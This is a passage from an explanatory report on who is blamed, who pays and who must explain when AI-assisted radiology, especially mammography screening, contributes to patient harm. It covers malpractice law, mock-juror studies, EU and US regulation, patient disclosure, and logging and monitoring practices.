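An institution can answer questions that a reader can't. When Google's system would have recalled far too many women in London, the team could explain that it had chosen the threshold using older scans, and correct the mistake. No reader could have discovered this from a single flag. A hospital can also explain why it trusted a product, what it told its readers, and what they were supposed to do when they disagreed with a score. An institution can't feel guilt, but it can change its rules and pay compensation.

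The hospital also controls whether readers can check the AI's output. In the study by Lebovitz and colleagues, only the lung radiologists regularly worked through their disagreements with the AI. Hanhart and Zohar attribute this to the images. A chest CT scan let radiologists scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans, whereas a single hand X-ray gave them little to investigate. A breast clinic could provide earlier mammograms, extra views and enough time to use them. Hanhart and Zohar conclude that training doctors to judge AI is of little use if their hospitals don't give them the time and means to do it.

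Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal fix to work. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to relevant human reasons and to suit what people can do. A rule that requires the reader to decide but gives her no way to assess a disputed flag would fall short. The EDITH rule that sends very high scores to arbitration comes closer, because the programme decides in advance how to handle some of the hardest disagreements and can defend that choice publicly.

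Some harms will be nobody's fault. Even if a programme tests its software properly, chooses a sensible threshold and gives its readers enough time, a careful reader might still dismiss the flag on a cancer that no radiologist could see. The woman would still be entitled to know that the software had flagged her mammogram, who dismissed the flag and why.

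## Who is blamed, and who pays, when a shared decision harms a patient?

Suppose the woman in the invented case learns that an AI flagged her mammogram a year before her diagnosis, and she sues. To win a negligence claim, she generally has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. A radiologist breaches the duty by failing to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same situation.

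Missing a cancer doesn't in itself breach that standard, because competent radiologists miss some. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that this is hard to explain to a jury. It quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice lawsuits against radiologists. He wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality on an old image, jurors can see it too and are reluctant to excuse a trained reader who missed it. An AI flag puts the reader in a worse position, because it suggests she had a warning at the time.

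In the US, a jury usually decides whether the doctor met the standard of care, after hearing from experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts, and English judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works out how existing American law would probably treat a doctor who uses AI. In its example, an AI recommends either the standard drug dose or an unusual one for a patient with ovarian cancer, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The table shows the likely result if the treatment harms the patient.

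| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | No |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | No |

Liability for harm depends only on the treatment given, regardless of the AI's advice. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use the AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, even if its unusual recommendations are better for patients.

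HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected the law to change gradually, with courts accepting reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. One reason is that American courts often protect doctors who follow a method used by a respectable minority of their profession, even if the method is old-fashioned.

Relying on the AI in good faith is not yet a safe defence. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, a policy article, compares it to relying on other faulty sources. Courts have let claims proceed against practitioners who relied on an incomplete intake form, and have generally been reluctant to reduce a doctor's liability when a drug company failed to warn of a side effect.

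The scheme is harder to apply to a mammogram, which has no equivalent of a standard dose. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the reader in the invented case breached the standard of care with or without the AI. If nobody could have seen it, the woman's lawyer would have to argue that a reasonable reader would have recalled her because of the flag alone. That would be difficult to win at present, because rejecting a flag is not unusual. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists who had judged a mammogram normal rejected 52% of the AI's alerts.

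Courts have had few chances to decide these questions. In 2019, Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI, and researchers who study liability still cite the shortage of real cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the first claims where AI may have played a part have reached NHS Resolution, the body that deals with negligence cases against England's public health service. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about misuse of AI.

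Lawsuits over earlier imaging technologies also began years after the technologies were introduced. According to Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction, the first over CT after 8 years, and the first over MRI after 4.

### Do people judge doctors as the scheme predicts?

Because real verdicts are rare, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The standard dose was 900 mg and the unusual dose was 4,500 mg. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

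In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. They included German doctors because doctors serve as court experts there. The table gives the average ratings, where higher means more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
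|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a 7-point scale.)

The scheme predicts low ratings for doctors who gave the unusual dose. Participants rated doctors lower for overruling the AI to give that dose, but not for following the AI's advice to give it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the 2023 participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally, and the 2020 participants slightly preferred accepting it. Following the AI therefore seems to give doctors some protection that the legal rules don't yet provide.

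The experiment can't separate respect for AI from hindsight. The patient was always harmed, so any AI advice a doctor rejected turned out to be right. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In 2020, Americans rated rejecting the standard dose 1.9 points lower than accepting it, but in 2023 the difference was 0.7 points.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Failing to see something on a scan is different from choosing a dose. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how jurors judge such a failure in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, with 1,334 American adults acting as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that each juror answered a single question,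 "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" An answer of "no" counted as siding with the patient.

The researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about the AI. Some also heard its false omission rate (for all-clears) or its false discovery rate (for flags). The table uses the results reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

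| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the lung cancer case, compared with no AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Some increase may be justified, because a flag gives the radiologist an extra reason to look carefully and the AI's success suggests that the abnormality was visible. However, unlike the jurors,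 the radiologist didn't know that the flag was correct.

The AI's missing the same abnormality did not significantly protect the radiologist unless jurors learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. In the brain bleed case, that information reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. Learning that half of the AI's flags were false removed the penalty for missing a bleed the AI had flagged, reducing the share from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effects were much smaller in the lung cancer case, and a rough calculation suggests they could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that jurors may have reacted to differences in the severity of the outcomes or in the diseases themselves.

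Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rates corrects this. That explanation fits the 50% false discovery rate, but it fits the 1% figure less well, because an AI whose all-clears are wrong only 1% of the time sounds impressive. Jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

In the earlier worked example of breast screening, about 92% of flags are false. A radiologist who dismissed a flag could use that figure in her defence if her hospital or the vendor had measured it. It may help her more than the 50% figure did in the experiment, though nobody has tested this.

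### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The order in which a radiologist works also affects how people judge her. In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 participants a version of the brain bleed case. In this version, a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms has a CT scan. The AI correctly flags it as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. Doctors then give the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

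The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compares two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

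The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for the radiologist who used no AI in the first experiment. An unaided first reading may therefore cancel most of the AI penalty, although the two figures come from different groups of participants. The radiologist who read twice also got an extra look at the images, so the experiment can't show whether participants gave her credit for that or for forming her own opinion first. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

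The reader in the invented case looked twice, once before the flag and once after. But she could prove this in court only if the software had recorded her first opinion, so locking in an unaided reading would give her some legal protection.

### From survey answers to verdicts

These percentages aren't estimates of how often patients would win, because the participants read a short summary and answered alone. Real jurors hear days of evidence, including experts who disagree about what the radiologist should have seen, and then deliberate together. Tobia and colleagues point out that expert witnesses on AI might shift jurors' views in either direction. Tacconelli and colleagues note that the German doctors in their study came from academic hospitals and may have had less experience of court work than court-appointed experts.

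Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. Jurors' attitudes still matter in settlements, because each side bases what it will offer or accept partly on the verdict it expects. But the experiments start with an injured patient who has already sued, so they can't show how often rejecting an AI's advice leads to an injury, how often an injured patient sues, or how much an insurer would pay. They also don't show whether radiologists change their behaviour to avoid being sued.

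The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages, since the researchers randomly assigned participants and changed only a few details. These comparisons are good evidence that people blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed if the AI caught it. The evidence is only weak for the mammogram case, because no version involved screening, where the patient has no symptoms and almost every flag is false.

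### The pressure to agree

If radiologists expect to be judged in this way, they have a reason to practise defensive medicine, ordering tests mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because AI wrongly flagged her scan is unlikely to be sued, but one who dismisses a correct flag may face a serious claim. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

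In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. If they had accepted them, and half had led to recalls, as with the alerts they did accept, the programme would have recalled roughly 580 more women. By the earlier estimate, about 46 of the 1,156 women had a cancer that further tests might have found.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's evidence too little weight. Fear of lawsuits would push them to give it more, which could do some good. But that pressure would be as strong for false flags as for correct ones, so it wouldn't help radiologists tell them apart.

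The mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had also missed than on one who used no AI. So a radiologist who becomes less careful after the AI finds nothing runs little extra legal risk, even though Taib and colleagues found that experienced readers detected far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them.

In a Society of Breast Imaging survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, making it the third most common. The survey wasn't about AI, however. In the closest experiment on behaviour, by Bernstein and colleagues, a promise to delete the AI's result reduced unnecessary scans only slightly. No real lawsuits were at stake, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

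### Claims against the hospital

A patient can also sue the hospital, which usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. American hospitals often use self-employed doctors, which complicates such claims, but a court may still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor was on its staff. The policy article on AI liability gives the example of an emergency doctor who misreads the output of a sepsis predictor. Emergency patients come to the hospital for care and don't choose their doctor, which strengthens the case for holding the hospital liable.

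A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. Courts already require hospitals to provide safe equipment and train staff to use it, and some legal scholars think a hospital could be liable for failing to vet an AI before using it. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI trained mostly on young, healthy people recommends blood pressure treatment. A hospital with mainly elderly patients could be liable for the resulting injuries, because guidelines for older people may differ.

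A badly chosen threshold, like the one at the London sites, could lead to a similar claim. Those sites were only testing Google's system, but a hospital that put such a system into use without checking its recall rate would struggle to defend that decision. A patient's lawyer would not need to know how the AI calculated any score, because the hospital's own records would show the problem.

In England, the NHS rather than the individual radiologist usually pays these claims. NHS Resolution has confirmed that its indemnity schemes cover care involving AI. It adds that a manufacturer may be liable under product liability law if its system fails. Even when the NHS pays, the radiologist may still have to answer to the General Medical Council.

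### Claims against the developer

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. It is hard to use against the developer of an opaque model, partly because a wrong output doesn't prove a defect. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% misses 1 in 10 cancers even when it works as described.

Suppose an AI clears a mammogram that shows a cancer, and the reader clears it too. To win a typical claim against the developer, the woman would have to establish a chain of facts:

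- The product was defective, which in many American states means showing that a safer and affordable design was possible.
- The defect, and not just the ordinary difficulty of the image, caused the AI to miss her cancer.
- The reader would have recalled her if the AI had flagged the scan.
- Earlier treatment would have improved her health.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* identifies opacity as a major obstacle to proving causation. Opacity matters most for the second item, since nobody can tell from the weights why the model missed this cancer. The third is difficult because radiologists reject many correct flags, so the developer could argue that a flag would have changed nothing.

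The patient could also use evidence other than an explanation of the single score. If the software missed far more cancers on one type of X-ray machine than on others, that would suggest a defect. Experts could also run the woman's scan through a later version. This is easier with imaging software than with a model that keeps learning, because the version that read her scan usually stays the same. But the developer holds most of the test results and old versions, and the patient has to persuade a court to order their release.

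American courts have also been unsure how to apply laws written for physical products to software. The policy article describes one court that dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient couldn't show how its error messages and failure had injured him. Another court upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software had made a catheter keep burning heart tissue.

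Contracts can also protect developers. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Nearly every imaging AI leaves the final decision to a doctor, so other developers could try the same defence.

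An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover the other's legal costs or damages. Whether the vendor or the hospital pays after a claim depends largely on which had more bargaining power when they agreed the contract. The party that is covered has less financial reason to prevent harm, whether by fixing faults, if it is the vendor, or by checking the software carefully, if it is the hospital.

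### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier for patients to prove a defect. Member states must change their national laws by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so many systems already in use will stay under the older rules.

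Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Two sets of its provisions address the problems opaque models create.

The first concerns evidence. A patient who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

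The second consists of presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts unless the manufacturer disproves them. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to provide;
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or a causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume either one that she shows is likely.

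These rules would help the woman whose cancer both the AI and the reader missed, but she could still lose. She could ask for the AI's results by type of X-ray machine, and if the manufacturer refused a court order to provide them, the court would presume a defect. But if the results showed nothing unusual, her case would be an ordinary miss by a product that was never expected to find every cancer. The manufacturer could also try to rebut the presumption of causation by showing how often readers dismiss the AI's flags.

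The Directive limits two of the defences available to American developers. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a mistake by someone else, such as a radiologist, doesn't reduce what it owes that person. A licence that left the final decision to doctors would therefore not be enough by itself to protect the manufacturer from liability.

The new rules don't make it easier to sue the radiologist. In Romania, a patient who sues a radiologist has to prove harm, fault and a causal link, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to bring, but withdrew it in 2025. The new rules may therefore encourage European patients to sue manufacturers more often, without settling when a radiologist is negligent for rejecting an AI flag.

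### The American doctors' proposals

The United States has no equivalent law, but its largest doctors' organisation, the American Medical Association (AMA), wants to change who pays. In October 2026 it set out a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the framework's general principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

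In its framework, the AMA also criticises the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) summarises the AMA's reasoning that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how it is developed and used. This is close to Elish's worry about the moral crumple zone.

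Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the proposal, developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers or vendors that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

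The "best placed" principle works well for some failures. Only the developer can know that its training images came mostly from one manufacturer's machines, and only the hospital can know that its recall rate doubled last month. The AMA's example is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check. The principle helps less with the disputed mammogram, where the software may have worked as advertised and only the reader looked at both the image and the flag.

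Patients' lawyers could object that shielding doctors from liability would remove the defendant patients can most easily sue. A patient who can't claim against the doctor and can't prove a defect in an opaque product may receive nothing. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve this, because an insurer pays only when the developer is liable. A shield would be fairer to patients if it came with disclosure rules and presumptions like Europe's.

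The shield's effect would also depend on what "used as intended" means. If the shield covered a radiologist who followed a wrong flag but not one who rejected a correct flag, it would add to the pressure to agree with the machine. If it protected a radiologist who accepted a wrong all-clear without examining the image properly, it would weaken a useful reason to be careful.

Developers could argue that they don't choose the hospital's threshold, its staffing or how long a radiologist spends on each scan. Greater liability may also discourage companies from developing useful tools, according to the policy article. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance.

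Radiologists disagree about who should be held responsible for errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

Some developers are beginning to accept part of the risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that healthcare providers are still the liable party in most US states, and described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for more autonomous systems. He pointed to Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance. A company whose AI reads scans without a radiologist would have an even stronger reason to insure itself, since no human reader would share the blame.

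### Paying without finding fault

Another option is to compensate patients without deciding whether anyone was negligent or any product defective. Price and colleagues mention the American programme for people injured by vaccines as a possible model. Florida has a similar programme for certain birth injuries, funded by fees from doctors and a charge on each birth. For medical AI, the policy article suggests a fee for each patient whose care involves an algorithm.

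Such a scheme would avoid the question of why an opaque model made a mistake. It could also weaken the pressure on radiologists to agree with the AI, because whether they rejected a flag would no longer determine whether the patient was paid. But it might reduce the incentive to prevent errors unless hospitals and developers with worse records paid higher fees. Florida's experience shows that lawyers may still fight over which injuries qualify, and some hospitals there have ended up liable for doctors' errors.

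Deciding who qualifies for compensation would be especially difficult in breast screening. In the Swedish trial, women developed interval cancers at similar rates with and without AI. A scheme that compensated every woman with an interval cancer after an AI reading would therefore pay many whose cancers ordinary reading would also have missed. Limiting payment to cancers missed because of the AI would require deciding whether the AI caused each miss, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

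## What duties and records keep someone answerable?

A compensation scheme could pay the woman in the invented case without anyone telling her what happened to her mammogram. To get an answer, she needs someone with a duty to give one, and that person needs good records. European and American law impose some of these duties, but most of the explanations they require are about the software in general. A hospital that wants to account for one decision has to keep records that neither set of rules specifies.

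### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples. Annex I lists the product laws, including the one on medical devices. Imaging software usually falls under Annex I, which gives patients fewer rights than people have under Annex III.

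The high-risk duties do not yet apply to imaging software. They were due to start in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

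The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified a match. It has no such list for imaging, so a mammography log could probably comply without recording the threshold or the reader's first opinion.

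Hospitals must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The woman in the invented case learned of her cancer after a year, so a clinic that kept logs for only six months would have deleted hers by then. Six months is hard to defend as suitable for screening, because an interval cancer can take two or three years to appear, but the Act does not set a longer minimum.

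The developer must give the hospital instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and how to interpret its output. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires information about the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose software gives a bare score would have little to report there. The instructions should still help the reader, who could learn from them how often the software is wrong and on which patients.

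**Human oversight.** The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The hospital must choose and support overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making readers aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since video warnings made no significant difference in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives readers a few seconds per scan can make them depend on the software, however well the developer has warned them. The Act's article on oversight also mentions only excessive reliance, although the radiologists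 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

**Explanations for the person affected.** The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so it will not usually help a screening patient. Because Annex III includes some uses in policing and the courts, a European defendant in Eric Loomis's position might have a stronger claim to an explanation than a woman whose cancer was missed.

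Where the right to an explanation applies, a person can ask what part the AI played and what the main points of the decision were. Nobody has to explain the model's calculation. A clinic could explain that the software flagged the mammogram, a reader looked again and found nothing, and the reader's opinion prevailed. A clinic using an opaque model can therefore meet this standard, as long as somebody recorded what happened.

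The EU's data protection law provides a separate right to information about some decisions made solely by automated means. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the AI Act's right matters only where the data protection right does not apply. The data protection right would not normally cover a radiologist's decision, but it might cover a decision by software alone to clear a mammogram. A court would have to decide whether such an all-clear affects a woman significantly enough for the right to apply.

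These duties could still change before 2028. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate equally protective product laws, and requires it to specify which duties by 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make the medical device rules the main framework for AI devices. Systems already in service are generally exempt unless someone modifies them substantially, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to SAIG's online guide to the deadlines.

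### The American test

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. The clinician would need, for example, a list of the patient data used, a plain-language explanation of the software's method and the evidence supporting it.

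A program that recommends an antibiotic, citing a guideline and the patient's test results, might qualify for the exemption. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mammography system can't qualify even if it explains its score perfectly.

Imaging AI must go through the FDA's device process, which relies mainly on evidence of performance. For software that helps find and assess suspicious areas, the FDA's rules require tests showing that radiologists do better with it. The labelling must describe the intended patients, the test results and the situations in which the software may fail. This approach is close to London's view that good evidence can justify using a tool nobody can explain.

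| Rule | What someone must explain | To whom | Does it cover a mammogram score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU instructions for use | Accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | The hospital | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU human oversight | The system's limits and the risk of over-reliance | The people overseeing it | Yes, from August 2028 |
| EU right to explanation | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | No, it covers only Annex III uses |
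| US decision-support exemption | The basis of each recommendation | The clinician | No, it excludes image analysis |
| US device rules | Test results and limitations | The FDA, and users through labelling | Yes, already |

Under all of these rules, a developer can sell mammography software without being able to say why it gave one woman's scan a score of 0.8.

### What should patients be told?

The AI Act also requires hospitals to tell people when they are subject to certain AI systems, but this duty too covers only systems listed in Annex III. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, Michigan Law Review, 2026) proposes a broader duty for American doctors, using radiology as the main example.

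Under the informed consent standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision about care. Courts already treat who makes the decisions as relevant when another surgeon takes over an operation, a trainee takes part or an outside service reads a scan. Rodriguez argues that AI raises the same issue when it shapes a diagnosis, so the patient should know about it.

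The proposed rule would apply once AI became a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The doctor would have to acknowledge the AI's part but would not have to explain how it worked. Patients would not gain a veto over the AI or a right to care without it. Rodriguez suggests implementing the rule through professional guidance, hospital policies, product labelling and materials that help patients decide.

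The rule suits opaque models because a doctor can follow it without knowing the reason for a score. Deciding when AI counts as a meaningful participant would be harder. In MASAI, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, which surely counts. Software that only reorders a radiologist's queue is a less obvious case, though the order could matter greatly to a patient with bleeding in the brain.

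Rodriguez bases the duty to give notice on the patient's right to know who or what exercised authority over her care. Critics could object that notice is of little use to a patient whose only alternative is to refuse the scan, but the right does not depend on having another option. Notice is also useful later, because a patient who knows that AI took part can ask for its output if something goes wrong.

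Patients seem to want to know when doctors use AI to report their images. In a Dublin survey described in AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*, 993 of 1,034 respondents (96%) thought doctors should tell patients. About 53% preferred to be told in writing and 34% wanted verbal consent. It is easy to agree to be told, however, and the reported answers don't show how much detail people want. Almost two thirds said that if a radiologist and AI both read a scan and the result was wrong, both would be at fault. Software can't answer a complaint, so a hospital that tells patients about its AI should also tell them who is responsible for it.

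A general notice would not tell the woman in the invented case that the software had flagged her scan and the reader had disagreed. A clinic could tell every such woman at the time. In PRAIM, that would have meant contacting the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected, most of whom would probably have worried needlessly. Contacting them would make sense only if the clinic could offer something useful, such as another reading or more imaging. Once a woman has been diagnosed, telling her about the flag no longer risks needless worry, and she has a strong claim to know.

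### Testing the software before use

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the joint position of five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The societies recommend testing an AI's accuracy on the population it will serve before use, and monitoring it afterwards. Where a model is hard to explain, they suggest asking for stronger evidence, including results from several outside centres and a prospective study in a similar setting.

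A local test measures how often the AI flags women much more precisely than what share of cancers it catches. Suppose a clinic runs the AI silently on 10,000 mammograms, as in the earlier example, and it flags 650 women, including 54 of the 60 with cancer. The 95% interval for the flag rate is about 6% to 7%, so the clinic would quickly notice a badly chosen threshold like the one in London. But the interval for sensitivity is about 80% to 95%, because it is based on only 60 cancers. The clinic can't tell from its own patients whether the software misses 1 cancer in 20 or 1 in 5, so it also needs results pooled from other hospitals.

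### What the log should contain

For each scan, a hospital that wants to reconstruct a decision should store:

- the AI's score and any mark it displayed;
- the software version, the threshold and the X-ray machine;
- the reader's opinion before she saw the AI output;
- her final decision and how long she spent on each look;
- her reason for overruling the AI, if she did;
- any later diagnosis.

Hospitals can easily forget to record the software version and the threshold for flagging a scan because both are the same for every woman on a given day. Without that record, nobody can tell after an update whether a score of 0.8 would have been flagged a year earlier. The purchase contract should also require the developer to archive old versions so that investigators can rerun them.

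When people record an opinion before seeing an AI's output, a reviewer can later tell which of their mistakes followed the AI's advice, which is impossible from the final answers alone. In an experiment reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. In the AI session, they recorded an answer and their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the AI's output led them to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right answers to wrong ones, judged by the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from.

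A reader who knows the AI's opinion is coming might record a careless first answer, which would make the log misleading. This did not seem to happen in the experiment, where the students' first answers were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. A radiologist with hundreds of scans to read might behave differently, so a hospital should compare her first readings with her past results.

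The reason for overruling the AI is useful only if it is specific. "Not suspicious" merely repeats the decision, whereas "marked area is a skin fold, unchanged since the last mammogram" gives a colleague something to check.

### Monitoring, and someone in charge of it

The log also lets a hospital watch for drift, a change in the software's performance as patients, equipment or versions change. Suppose the clinic screens 200 women a week and the AI usually flags 13 of them. The weekly total would rarely exceed 23 by chance. If a new X-ray machine doubled the flag rate, the clinic would probably notice within a week or two.

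A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If sensitivity dropped from 90% to 80%, the AI would catch 48 of the year's 60 cancers, down from 54 the year before. A difference of that size between two years could be due to chance, and the clinic would learn of some of the missed cancers only much later. A steady flag rate is therefore weak evidence that the software still finds cancers.

Someone also has to act on these figures. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, advice for companies, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalating problems. In a screening clinic, the named reviewer should be able to change the threshold or switch the software off. Otherwise she could be blamed for a problem she reported but had no power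 to fix.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where institutions have not clearly assigned such responsibilities or do not carry them out. The term does not mean that no law applies. The paper proposes a framework that assigns responsibilities from design onwards and includes monitoring, incident investigations, and ways for patients to learn what happened and seek redress.

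### Investigating one missed cancer

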